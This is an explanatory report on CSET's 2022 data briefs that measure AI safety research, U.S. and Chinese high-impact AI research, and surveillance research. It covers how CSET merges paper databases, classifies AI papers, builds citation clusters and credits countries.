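# CSET's 2022 data briefs on AI safety research, U.S. and Chinese high-impact AI research, and surveillance research

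## CSET and how it counts research papers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It started work in January 2019 and studies how progress in artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology affects security. Its main audience is the U.S. government. By early 2022, its experts had advised Congress, on request, on provisions of the annual defense authorization acts and had received a dozen invitations to testify at hearings. Open Philanthropy, the Hewlett Foundation and several other donors fund CSET. It presents work by its data team in data briefs, which are short reports that each cover one analysis of data. CSET aims to give officials figures, and the method behind them, on questions such as which country leads in a field of research.

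Three data briefs from early 2022, all co-written by CSET analyst Ashwin Acharya, count research papers to answer questions about AI. In January, *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) examined who publishes the computer vision research that governments could use to watch people. CSET also lists *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, by Acharya and Brian Dunn, among its January publications. In February, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) looked for research on preventing unintended behavior in AI systems.

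Other CSET data briefs that year used different kinds of data. *Chinese and U.S. University Rankings* (Corrigan and Rodriguez, 2022), published in January, tracked the two countries' universities in two global rankings. *A Competitive Era for China's Universities*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Alan Omar Loera Martinez and Anna Puglisi, published in March, used budget and expense reports to estimate Chinese government funding for higher education and science.

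### The merged corpus

The briefs that count papers all draw on CSET's merged corpus, a database that combines several collections of scholarly literature and removes the duplicates. CSET's *Counting AI Research*, a data brief on how the choice of sources changes the totals, lists six:

- Web of Science, a citation index that the company Clarivate sells;
- Dimensions, a research database from the company Digital Science;
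- Microsoft Academic Graph, Microsoft's database of scholarly work;
- arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal;
- Papers With Code, a site that tracks results on AI benchmarks;
- China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese-language database.

The same paper often appears in several of these sources, with slightly different records. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) explains how CSET merged the records when the corpus had four sources, without arXiv and Papers With Code. The software compares titles, abstracts, publication years, authors' surnames, citations and DOIs (the standard identification numbers for publications). If two records match on at least three of these, it treats them as one paper. It then compares the wording of titles and abstracts among papers from the same year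 and merges those that are nearly identical.

This procedure reduced 382.8 million records to 237.6 million distinct documents, of which only 108.9 million were articles with at least one traceable reference or citation. This difference probably explains why CSET's figures for the size of the corpus vary so much. Acharya and colleagues put it at over 100 million publications, while CSET reported more than 270 million documents for May 2022.

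A count that leaves out CNKI misses much of what Chinese researchers write for Chinese readers. CSET found that as of 2018, the Seven Sons of National Defense, a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the military, published more AI research in mainly English-language venues than in Chinese-language ones. A count of English-language venues alone would presumably have missed most of their earlier work.

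Even with a Chinese source added, CSET's citation data is less complete for Chinese-language papers than for English-language ones. CNKI did not supply citation links, so CSET had to reconstruct them from the text of the papers. Rahkovsky and colleagues matched about 50 percent of the non-Chinese references in CNKI articles, against about 75 percent of references in Web of Science. Of the 33.5 million distinct documents with a Chinese title, 4 million (about 12 percent) had both a reference and a citation in the data, compared with about 32 percent of documents with an English title. CNKI therefore adds more to a count of papers than to any measure that depends on citations.

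### Deciding which papers are about AI

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI, and the vocabulary changes so quickly that a fixed list of search terms becomes outdated within a few years. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) used arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose and editors review, instead of writing their own definition. They counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. Of about 1.06 million arXiv papers from 2010 through 2019, 107,380 met this criterion.

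They then trained a classifier on these examples. It uses SciBERT, a language model trained on a large body of scientific text, to turn a paper's title and abstract into numbers, from which it predicts whether the paper would carry an AI tag. The classifier can then label papers that never appeared on arXiv. Separate versions predict single subjects such as computer vision.

Two measures describe how well this works. Precision is the share of papers labeled as AI that really carry an AI tag. Recall is the share of papers with an AI tag that the method finds. On arXiv papers held back from training, Dunham and colleagues compared three methods:

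| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 100 AI terms | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Model using 797 weighted keywords, after a method by the publisher Elsevier | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| SciBERT classifier | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The large gain is in recall: the keyword search missed more than half of the AI papers.

These scores hold for arXiv, where about one paper in ten is about AI. Dunham and colleagues had no correct labels for Web of Science, so they could only check whether the results there looked plausible. The results passed that check, as the computer vision version flagged 99 percent of articles in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* and 1 percent of those in thermodynamics. But precision falls when AI papers are rarer. If the classifier mislabeled non-AI papers at the same rate in a collection where 3 percent of papers were about AI, its precision would drop from 83 percent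 to roughly 58 percent. The real drop is probably smaller, because papers far from AI, such as those on medieval history, are easier to reject than papers on statistics.

The classifier works only on English text. For Chinese-language papers, CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes a search for set terms and phrases, the kind of method that did poorly in the English test. In July 2023, CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared four ways of finding AI papers and recommended the same combination, with the arXiv-trained classifier for English and keyword search for Chinese. It reports that the classifier performed much better than the alternatives on English text. Dunham co-wrote this comparison too, so it is not an outside test.

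The scope of "AI" also differs. When Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the classifier, they based the general AI label on the tags for artificial intelligence, machine learning and multiagent systems, and gave vision, language and robotics separate labels. A paper can therefore count as robotics without counting as AI.

### Research clusters and the Map of Science

Rahkovsky and colleagues built research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers elsewhere. Because the grouping ignores keywords, papers on the same problem can end up together even if their authors use different terms for it.

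1. They took about 55 million papers that had at least one reference and at least one citation, and linked each paper to those it cited. This produced a network of 1.4 billion links.
2. They ran the Leiden algorithm, a program for finding groups in networks. It searches for a division in which links fall inside groups much more often than they would if papers were sorted at random.
3. They tried 20 settings for how finely the program divides the network, and kept the one that gave clusters of several hundred papers on average.
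4. They dissolved clusters with fewer than 50 papers, which had proved unstable from one run to the next. That left 126,915.
5. They assigned the remaining papers, including recent ones that nobody had cited yet, to the clusters with which they shared the most citation links. About 4 million papers had links too weak to place.

The finished set held 104.9 million papers. CSET treats a cluster as an AI cluster if the classifier or the Chinese keyword search labels more than half of its papers as AI.

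Rahkovsky and colleagues used review articles, which usually survey one coherent subject, to test how closely clusters match what a researcher would call a topic. On average, 24 percent of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review. This means that a subject normally spreads over several clusters, so anyone who measures a field by selecting a few clusters will leave part of it out. The figure hardly changed when they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, so the method is stable overall, but the membership of individual clusters can shift. CSET also redrew the whole set in August 2021.

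The Map of Science is an interactive display that shows each cluster as a dot. A layout program places dots close together when the citation links between their clusters are strong. The strength of the tie from cluster A to cluster B is the number of links between them divided by all of A's links to other clusters. If A has 1,000 links to other clusters and 200 of them connect to B, the strength is 0.2. Two clusters on similar subjects can therefore be far apart on the map if their papers rarely cite each other.

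### Assigning papers to countries

CSET assigns a paper to a country by the institutions where its authors worked when they published it, not by their nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford, for example, counts toward the U.S. total.

A national count describes where research takes place, which is not quite the same as the talent a country has produced or can rely on keeping, and the difference is large in AI. A CSET data brief found that nearly 70 percent of the most influential AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. In a sample of 675 leading researchers that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) revisited, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at U.S. institutions in 2019. When the Carnegie Endowment checked again, 87 of them were still at U.S. institutions and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. Any papers those ten now write count for China.

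Rahkovsky and colleagues could not find a country for 40.6 million of the 104.9 million papers in clusters, mostly because the software could not interpret the authors' addresses. Among the about 55 million papers with both references and citations, only 10 million lacked a country.

Papers with authors in more than one country need a further rule. Acharya and colleagues give the example of a paper by authors from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. Full counting credits China and the United States with one whole paper each, while fractional counting divides the credit for one paper between them.

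| Rule | China | United States | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under full counting, a country gets only one credit for a paper, even if several of its authors are from there, as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) notes for the CSET figures it republishes. National totals add up to more than the number of papers, so national shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Fractional totals add up to the number of papers, but a country whose researchers often work with foreigners loses credit relative to one whose researchers collaborate mostly with each other.

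Another method weights credit by author. If a paper had three authors at Tsinghua and one at Carnegie Mellon, China would receive 0.75 and the United States 0.25, whereas an even split between countries would give each half. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that publishes a tracker of critical technologies, uses this method.

CSET has not always used the same rule to credit papers with authors in more than one country. In the surveillance brief, Acharya and colleagues split credit evenly between countries. *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, CSET's later guide to good practice, recommends full counting, which gives everyone full credit, because nobody outside a team can observe how much each author contributed. That is a fair objection to any split, though full counting also relies on an assumption about each author's contribution.

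### Citation percentiles

Counting papers gives a minor conference paper the same weight as a landmark result. Analysts use citations to tell them apart, but raw totals are misleading because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and citations are more common in some fields than in others. A citation percentile corrects for this by ranking a paper only against papers from the same year and field. If 20,000 computer science papers came out in 2019, one with more citations than 19,000 of the others is at the 95th percentile, at the edge of the top 5 percent.

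The number of papers that count as highly cited depends on the citation threshold and the comparison group. The threshold may be the top 10, 5 or 1 percent. CSET ranks papers within broad subject fields, while the Australian institute ranks them among the papers its own keyword searches return. A paper on language models could easily be in the top 10 percent of all computer science papers but not in the top 10 percent of a narrower, more heavily cited group.

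A high percentile shows that other researchers used or at least mentioned a paper. It is weaker evidence of quality, and weaker still for work that circulates mainly in Chinese, because the matching software misses many citations in CNKI.

### What publication counts leave out

Paper counts include only research that someone chose to publish, so they leave out classified work. The U.S. Department of Defense does publish a good deal, and Emelia Probasco and Autumn Toney examined more than 100,000 papers by authors affiliated with the department in a June 2024 data brief. But in introducing their analysis, CSET cautions that the effects of the department's research spending go far beyond what it discloses.

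The merged corpus includes arXiv preprints, which private laboratories often use to report results. CSET points to an OpenAI preprint that ranked in the highest percentile of computer science papers for 2019 without a journal's involvement. The corpus omits research that companies keep private, and the amount of it may change over time. Using data from August 2020, Heston and Page found in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* that U.S. companies were seeking more AI researchers while their AI publications did not increase. Job advertisements are an indirect measure, but one would expect this pattern if companies were publishing a smaller share of their work. If so, a flat publication count could hide growth in research.

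Papers also do not show who uses a technology. Research crosses borders freely, and Acharya and colleagues note that companies in smaller countries with skilled workforces, such as Singapore or Israel, can adapt methods from the large producers. For surveillance, they point to the number of cameras, the government's ability to combine data from different sources, and the norms and institutions that help citizens resist monitoring or leave them exposed to it.

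## How much research is about AI safety: Toner and Acharya, February 2022

Toner and Acharya used the Map of Science to find research on unintended behavior in AI systems, follow its growth and see which countries produce it. They took AI safety to mean technical research, which leaves out law, politics and social science. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, but did not present these as a complete list.

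Robustness research concerns AI systems that generally work well but fail in certain circumstances. Some failures result from attacks. An attacker may alter an input so that the system misreads it (an adversarial example) or tamper with the training data (data poisoning). Other failures are accidental, as when a model is used in conditions that its training data did not cover.

Interpretability research aims to make the inner workings of machine learning models understandable. A model's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Anyone who has the model can look at these numbers, but they are extremely hard to interpret, so researchers develop tools that turn them into a form people can follow.

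In reward learning, a model has to learn what its objective should be, often from people, as well as how to achieve it. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, it observes behavior and infers which reward would explain it. Developers usually write down the objective themselves, such as labeling as many pictures as possible correctly, and train the model to maximize it. This can go wrong if no simple measure captures the real goal.

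### From search terms to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya chose their search terms using three overviews of the field: a 2018 article by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, a list of example topics for an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy (one of CSET's funders), and a 2018 literature review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They then selected clusters in four steps.

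1. They settled on 25 terms, including "adversarial example," "safe exploration," "imitation learning," "human feedback" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab." They left out terms that are common throughout machine learning, such as "distributional shift."
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained one of the terms and at least 50 percent were about AI. There were 42.
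3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster and removed clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. That left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, estimated what share was relevant, and dropped clusters below 40 percent. Eight remained.

The 5 percent threshold is low on purpose, because a cluster on a safety problem may contain many relevant papers that use other words, and reading by hand can remove false positives. The five clusters that failed the last step scored 28 percent or less and the eight that passed scored at least 56 percent, so any threshold between those scores would have given the same result as 40 percent.

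| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and similar attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
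| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% (appendix: 56%) |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to teach robots | 435 | 62% (appendix: 59%) |

The estimates for two reward learning clusters differ between the brief's main text and its appendix. The gap for the cluster on inverse reinforcement learning is 25 percentage points, which sampling error is unlikely to explain because the margin of error is 10 points. One of the two values is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier round of screening. Both clusters pass the 40 percent test with either estimate.

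The margin of error also does not cover disagreement about what counts as relevant. Toner and Acharya found this much harder to decide for interpretability than for robustness. They rejected a cluster on natural language processing that included studies of how models represent language. They estimated that 16 percent of the cluster was relevant but called the figure especially tentative, because they could not clearly distinguish studying such models from building better ones.

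### Growth by area and region

The United States published the most in all three areas, but the other regions ranked differently in each.

The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Output grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from about 2017. U.S. and Chinese output both rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but the United States remained clearly ahead. The two most cited papers introduced adversarial examples. In the earlier one, from 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus and a white dog as ostriches.

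Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their search terms make this hard to judge. Two of their ten robustness terms contain the word "adversarial." They chose to omit "distributional shift," a standard name for one source of accidental failures, so a cluster about such failures was less likely to reach the 5 percent threshold.

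In interpretability research, the European Union came a close second and China was far behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a 2016 privacy law, may have encouraged this research in Europe. The law has provisions on a person's right to an explanation of how an organization has processed their data, which raised the prospect of a legal duty to explain AI decisions. The timing fits, but Toner and Acharya have no direct evidence for the link, and lawyers dispute whether the right applies to machine learning.

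An English search could have missed Chinese-language work, so Toner and Acharya also ran some searches with Chinese translations of their terms. They found no further clusters, and concluded that Chinese researchers either publish this work in English or cite enough English-language papers to end up in the same clusters. Another possible explanation is that CSET has too little citation data on Chinese-language papers for the software to link and group them. In a May 2022 summary of the brief, Acharya also raised the question of whether Chinese researchers think of robustness and AI safety in the same terms as Western ones.

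Reward learning grew more steadily, and its three most cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. The European Union was again second, though with little recent growth, and China was third after growing strongly between 2015 and 2019. All three clusters belong to research on how people and robots interact. Many of the papers are about learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a task and tries to copy it. Toner and Acharya called including this work a borderline decision, because much of it seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They concluded that reward learning fits the label "AI safety" less well than the other two areas.

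### Less than 1 percent of AI research

The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers. For comparison, Toner and Acharya found nearly 2,000 clusters in which more than half of the papers were about AI. These clusters contain over 1.9 million papers.

15,197 ÷ 1,900,000 ≈ 0.8 percent

From this, Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may make up less than 1 percent of AI research. Their calculation counts every paper in the eight clusters as safety research. Multiplying the size of each cluster by its estimated share of relevant papers leaves about 12,700 papers (0.67 percent) with the estimates in the main text, or 12,400 (0.65 percent) with those in the appendix. Without the reward learning clusters, the share is about 0.5 percent.

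Other adjustments raise the figure slightly. Toner and Acharya estimate that the five clusters they rejected in the last step contain about 530 relevant papers. They also describe another cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, and judged 41 percent of them relevant. This cluster was excluded because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. Its most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, but its second most cited is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that turned general worries about AI into technical research problems. The filter therefore clearly left out some safety research, though not many papers. With all six clusters included, the share is a little over 0.7 percent.

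The larger uncertainty is about safety papers in clusters that the search did not flag, and Toner and Acharya say there are probably plenty of them. For instance, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning might sit in a cluster that is mostly about deep reinforcement learning. If 1 percent of the papers in the remaining AI clusters were about safety, they would add almost 19,000 papers, more than the eight safety clusters hold, and bring the total to about 1.7 percent. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much safety research had formed its own clusters than of how much existed. Toner and Acharya ask readers to treat the brief as an initial, exploratory look.

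CSET's later work confirms that safety terms are scattered widely across AI research. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched AI papers from 2010 through 2021 for 13 terms from a risk management framework by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. The terms appeared in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent of the total. AI papers that mentioned safety were spread over 9,120 clusters, and those that mentioned robustness over 8,758. Many of these papers have little to do with the safety of AI systems, such as those that use AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets. The true share of safety research must lie in the wide range between the share of papers in dedicated clusters and the share of all papers that use the terms.

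### After the clusters changed

CSET redrew the clusters in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen theirs but before they published. The original clusters no longer exist, so the brief lists the most similar new cluster for each.

Toney and Probasco's study offers a partial check on whether the findings survived this change. They found 18 clusters in the new map in which at least 25 percent of papers contained one of their 13 terms. Four of these are successors to the 2022 brief's three robustness clusters and the larger of its interpretability clusters. These groups of papers are evidently cohesive enough to appear under different search terms and a new clustering. None of the 18 is a reward learning cluster, but this is only weak evidence about that area because none of the 13 terms refers to it.

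Another of the 18 replaced a cluster that Toner and Acharya had rejected because only about 15 percent of its papers seemed relevant. They could not identify a theme in the old cluster, which included papers on negotiation and English classes. The new cluster is about explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning systems to people. Repeating the 2022 selection on the new map could therefore produce a different list.

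The data also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Learning from human feedback appears in the brief as a robotics topic, but it has since become a standard part of training chatbots.

### The 1 to 3 percent figure in *Science*

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) names the brief among the important papers on classifying AI research. More prominently, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024) that an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. They cited the brief and the Research Almanac, a collection of research statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data platform. Acharya co-wrote the *Science* paper, so the citation is not independent.

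The brief's estimate of less than 1 percent is below the range. ETO's estimate that spring was 2 percent, in the middle of the range. Bengio and colleagues probably started from ETO's figure and allowed a margin on either side, though they do not explain how they arrived at the range.

Bengio and colleagues used the figure to argue that humanity puts far more resources into making AI powerful than into making it safe. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Both 0.7 and 3 percent are far below a third, so the choice between them hardly matters for this argument. The difference between counting papers and measuring budgets matters more. If a company published its safety research but kept its product research private, safety would make up a much larger share of its papers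 than of its spending. The work that Bengio and colleagues want to fund is also broader than the three areas in the brief, and includes tests for dangerous capabilities and defenses against misuse.

### Later counts

ETO classifies individual papers, so it can find a safety paper in a cluster on another subject. CSET staff first labeled a set of articles by hand. ETO says its team then wrote simple rules to predict whether an article was about safety, and kept those with a precision of at least 74 percent. Some rules used keywords, and others used clues such as the year of publication. The team used the rules to label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set. A rule that favored recent papers would make the field's growth look faster than it was.

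ETO's definition is also much broader than the brief's. It covers research meant to ensure that AI systems in real use do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects. Besides robustness, explainability and reward specification, it includes bias, fairness methods, monitoring, testing and user training. It excludes studies of AI safety research, such as the 2022 brief, and most research on protecting privacy in machine learning.

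ETO has published three sets of figures, all for English-language articles:

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of AI research | With U.S. authors | With Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% | 21% | 12% |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) and the second from its *Still a drop in the bucket* (a year later). The total and share in the third row are derived from ETO's *AI safety* page and its matching figures for all AI research.

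ETO's *Who cares about trust?* points out that Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters held 29,858 articles from the latest five years, almost the same number as ETO's classifier found. But the two totals do not cover all the same papers, because several of the clusters are about privacy and ETO's definition excludes most privacy research.

The U.S. share fell partly because China's output grew faster. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States and by 365 percent in China. But changes in the data must also account for some of the drop, because the U.S. total fell even though annual U.S. output rose. The percentages in the table imply about 13,500 U.S. articles for 2018–2023, while ETO lists only 11,829 for 2019–2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions new and more accurate information about where authors work, which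 is one likely cause.

Safety research makes up about 4.5 percent of AI articles with U.S. authors and 1.5 percent of those with Chinese authors. Among the most cited 10 percent of safety articles from each year, 30 percent have U.S. authors and 16 percent have Chinese authors.

Safety research has grown much faster at the leading machine learning conferences than in AI research as a whole. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, a figure that excludes NeurIPS because it had not yet taken place. The researchers defined safety more narrowly than ETO, putting fairness and general work on reliability and explainability in separate categories, so a looser definition does not explain the higher share in 2026. However, the conference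 papers are a small and selective part of the literature, which leaves out preprints and workshop papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, much as in Toner and Acharya's clusters, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of deception by AI systems were almost absent at first but have since become areas of their own.

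## China and the United States in highly cited AI research: Acharya and Dunn, January 2022

By the early 2020s, China was well known to publish many AI papers, but observers disagreed about their quality. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2017 that China lagged behind the United States and the United Kingdom in fundamental AI research. In 2021, several Chinese researchers wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that China still lacked truly original ideas in AI.

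Citation data suggested that China was closing the gap with the United States. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in March 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI ranked each year's AI papers by citations. The U.S. share of the top 10 percent had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, when China's share was 26.5 percent. They extended the trend of the previous five years in a straight line and forecast that China would match the U.S. share of the top 10 percent in 2020 and of the top 1 percent in 2025.

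Acharya and Dunn compared the two countries' high-impact research from 2010 to 2019, using CSET's research clusters to find AI papers.

### Citations and conferences

Acharya and Dunn counted publications in the top 5 percent by citations, and also papers at 13 top AI conferences. Computer scientists often publish their main results at conferences instead of in journals. Reviewers accept or reject these papers before other researchers have had much chance to cite them, so the conference count does not depend on later citations.

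The citation count includes arXiv preprints, since private laboratories often report their results there. Leaving out preprints would probably have lowered the U.S. total more than China's, because OpenAI and several other leading laboratories that publish this way are American.

| Measure | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China's top-5-percent publications compared with U.S. output | Half | Equal |
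| China's share of papers at the 13 conferences | 13% | 31% |
| U.S. share of papers at the 13 conferences | 55% | 51% |

China gained on both measures. In 2019 it was level with the United States in highly cited publications but still 20 percentage points behind at the conferences. One possible reason for the difference is that the citation measure covers a much wider range of work, including journal articles on industrial uses of AI that would not normally appear at a leading AI conference.

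China had a disproportionate share of the top papers in clusters on general-purpose computer vision and on the use of AI in surveillance and industry. The United States was overrepresented in new deep learning methods, such as transformers (the design behind most large language models) and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. It was also overrepresented in AI ethics and safety. This somewhat supports the view that U.S. researchers did more of the fundamental work, although general-purpose computer vision is more than an application.

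### Joint papers

U.S.-Chinese collaborations made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI publications in 2019. The percentage is the same for both because each joint paper counts toward both national totals, which were about equal.

Acharya and Dunn also found that the two countries together publish about 65 percent of highly cited AI research. If this figure holds for 2019 and joint papers are counted once, each country contributed to about 37 percent of the world's highly cited AI papers. Each would have published about 28 percent without the other and 9 percent jointly.

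Collaboration is much less common in AI research as a whole. Cady and Etzioni found that only 5.5 percent of U.S. AI papers also had an author in China. Joint papers may be cited more because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, or because collaboration improves the work or brings it to more readers.

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, tried to separate these explanations with a matching experiment, which compares cases that are similar in other respects. They found that the two countries' research had more impact when they worked together than when either worked without the other. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so the joint teams may have been stronger to begin with.

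Much of this collaboration depends on migration. Of the AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54 percent worked with U.S.-based coauthors afterward, compared with 3 percent of scientists in China with similar careers who had not made that move.

CSET updated the analysis in its guide *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, this time with the top 10 percent of papers. CSET found that in 2021, U.S.-Chinese collaborations made up 28 percent of highly cited AI papers with U.S. authors but only about 17 percent of those with Chinese authors. Both percentages refer to the same joint papers, so China must have had roughly 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Without the joint papers, the ratio would be about 1.9. This fits CSET's finding that much of China's gain on the United States came from research without foreign partners.

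### How the method changes the date

Analysts have given very different dates for when China draws level with the United States or passes it in highly cited AI research.

| Count | Citation threshold | How the analysts found AI papers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 10% | Subject labels in Microsoft Academic Graph | 2020 (forecast) |
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 1% | Subject labels in Microsoft Academic Graph | 2025 (forecast) |
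| CSET, June 2020 | Top 1% | Classifier trained on arXiv | 2018 |
| Acharya and Dunn | Top 5% | Research clusters | 2019 |
| CSET's update | Top 10% | Classifier trained on arXiv | 2016 |

The June 2020 result comes from *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, in which Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) tried several thresholds and found that less demanding ones generally give China a larger share. This may help explain why China passes the United States in 2016 at the top 10 percent but only draws level in 2019 at the top 5 percent. But CSET also replaced the clusters with its classifier between the two counts.

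The threshold cannot explain why China passes the United States at the top 1 percent in 2018, a year before it draws level at the top 5 percent. Part of the reason may be that Murdick and colleagues left out every paper with authors in more than one of China, the United States and the European Union. Removing a U.S.-Chinese paper lowers both countries' totals by one and so cannot change which is ahead, but removing a U.S.-European paper lowers only the U.S. total. Because U.S. researchers have closer ties than Chinese researchers to other leading producers of AI research, the rule probably made China appear to pass the United States earlier.

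Murdick and colleagues thought this rule had little effect, because only 4 percent of AI papers had authors in several of the regions. But they were counting the top 1 percent, where international papers are probably much more common, as they are in Acharya and Dunn's top 5 percent.

Murdick and colleagues also examined why their date was seven years earlier than the Allen Institute's forecast for the same threshold. They found three likely causes:

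- The two methods for identifying AI papers had an overlap of only 29 percent.
- Cady and Etzioni inferred countries from clues such as web addresses. They treated institutions with a .com or .edu address as American, for example, which would include the Chinese company Alibaba. CSET used recorded locations, and the two methods disagreed for 10 percent of articles.
- Many papers have exactly the same number of citations. CSET included every paper tied at the threshold, while Cady and Etzioni had no stated rule for ties. CSET also took the highest citation count from three databases, while they used only one.

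The choice of database alone could move the date by one to three years. The date also varies by branch of AI. At the top 1 percent, China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not done so in natural language processing by 2019.

### The disagreement with the Australian institute

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and CSET reached different conclusions about papers published from 2018 through 2022, even though both used the top 10 percent by citations. ASPI found that China produced more highly cited machine learning research than the United States and that the two countries were about equal in natural language processing. CSET found the United States ahead in both fields.

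CSET identified four differences in method:

| Step | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the papers | Merged corpus of six sources | Web of Science |
| Finding relevant papers | Software that predicts a paper's field | Keyword searches of titles and abstracts |
| Papers with authors in several countries | Full credit to each country | Credit divided according to the number of authors |
| Comparison group for citations | Papers in the same subject field | Papers found by ASPI's keyword searches |

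The comparison changed all four together, so it cannot show how much each one matters. At least two of them could favor the United States in CSET's count. CSET's corpus includes arXiv, where U.S. laboratories publish much of their work. Full credit also helps a country whose researchers are often a minority on international teams, since ASPI's method gives that country only a small share of the credit for each paper.

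CSET found China ahead in AI as a whole but behind in machine learning and natural language processing. Both can be true because AI includes other fields, such as computer vision, where China is particularly strong. Computer vision made up about 32 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022, according to CSET figures that OODA Loop, a technology news site, took from Axios.

ASPI's later figures also show China ahead. Computer Weekly reports that ASPI counted 8,672 Chinese and 3,454 U.S. publications on advanced data analytics from 2019 through 2023. The top ten institutions by highly cited publications were all in China.

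### Papers in Chinese

CSET's *Counting AI Research* compares the number of AI publications with and without CNKI, a Chinese-language database. CSET deliberately included CNKI and warns that its totals may therefore differ from those of other analysts. English-language sources can omit a large amount of research. A search for "machine learning" in Scopus, a database of mainly English-language research, returned 4,365 articles from China, while a search for the equivalent Chinese term in CNKI returned 10,733 results, though some work may appear in both.

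These papers matter less for Acharya and Dunn's comparison because CSET's citation data for CNKI is incomplete, so few of the papers are likely to reach the top 5 percent.

CSET's current public data have a narrower scope. In November 2025, Our World in Data said the CSET series it republishes covered publications in English and Chinese. By April 2026, it said the series included only articles with an English title or abstract, and that many Chinese journals were missing from the sources. An older Chinese total may not be comparable with a newer one, because the two may cover different languages.

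### Do researchers mainly cite their own country?

A Chinese paper could become highly cited without much influence elsewhere if Chinese researchers mainly cite one another. Acharya and Dunn found that highly cited Chinese publications received 35 percent of their citations from outside China. U.S. publications received more international citations.

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, tested for such a divide at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They began with 9,460 papers from 2012 through 2021 and removed those without usable data on authors' institutions, those from large multinational companies and those with authors in more than one region. This left 1,792 papers from China, the United States and Europe.

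| Papers that cite | Share of citations to U.S. papers | Share of citations to Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. papers | 41% | 9% |
| Chinese papers | 34% | 21% |

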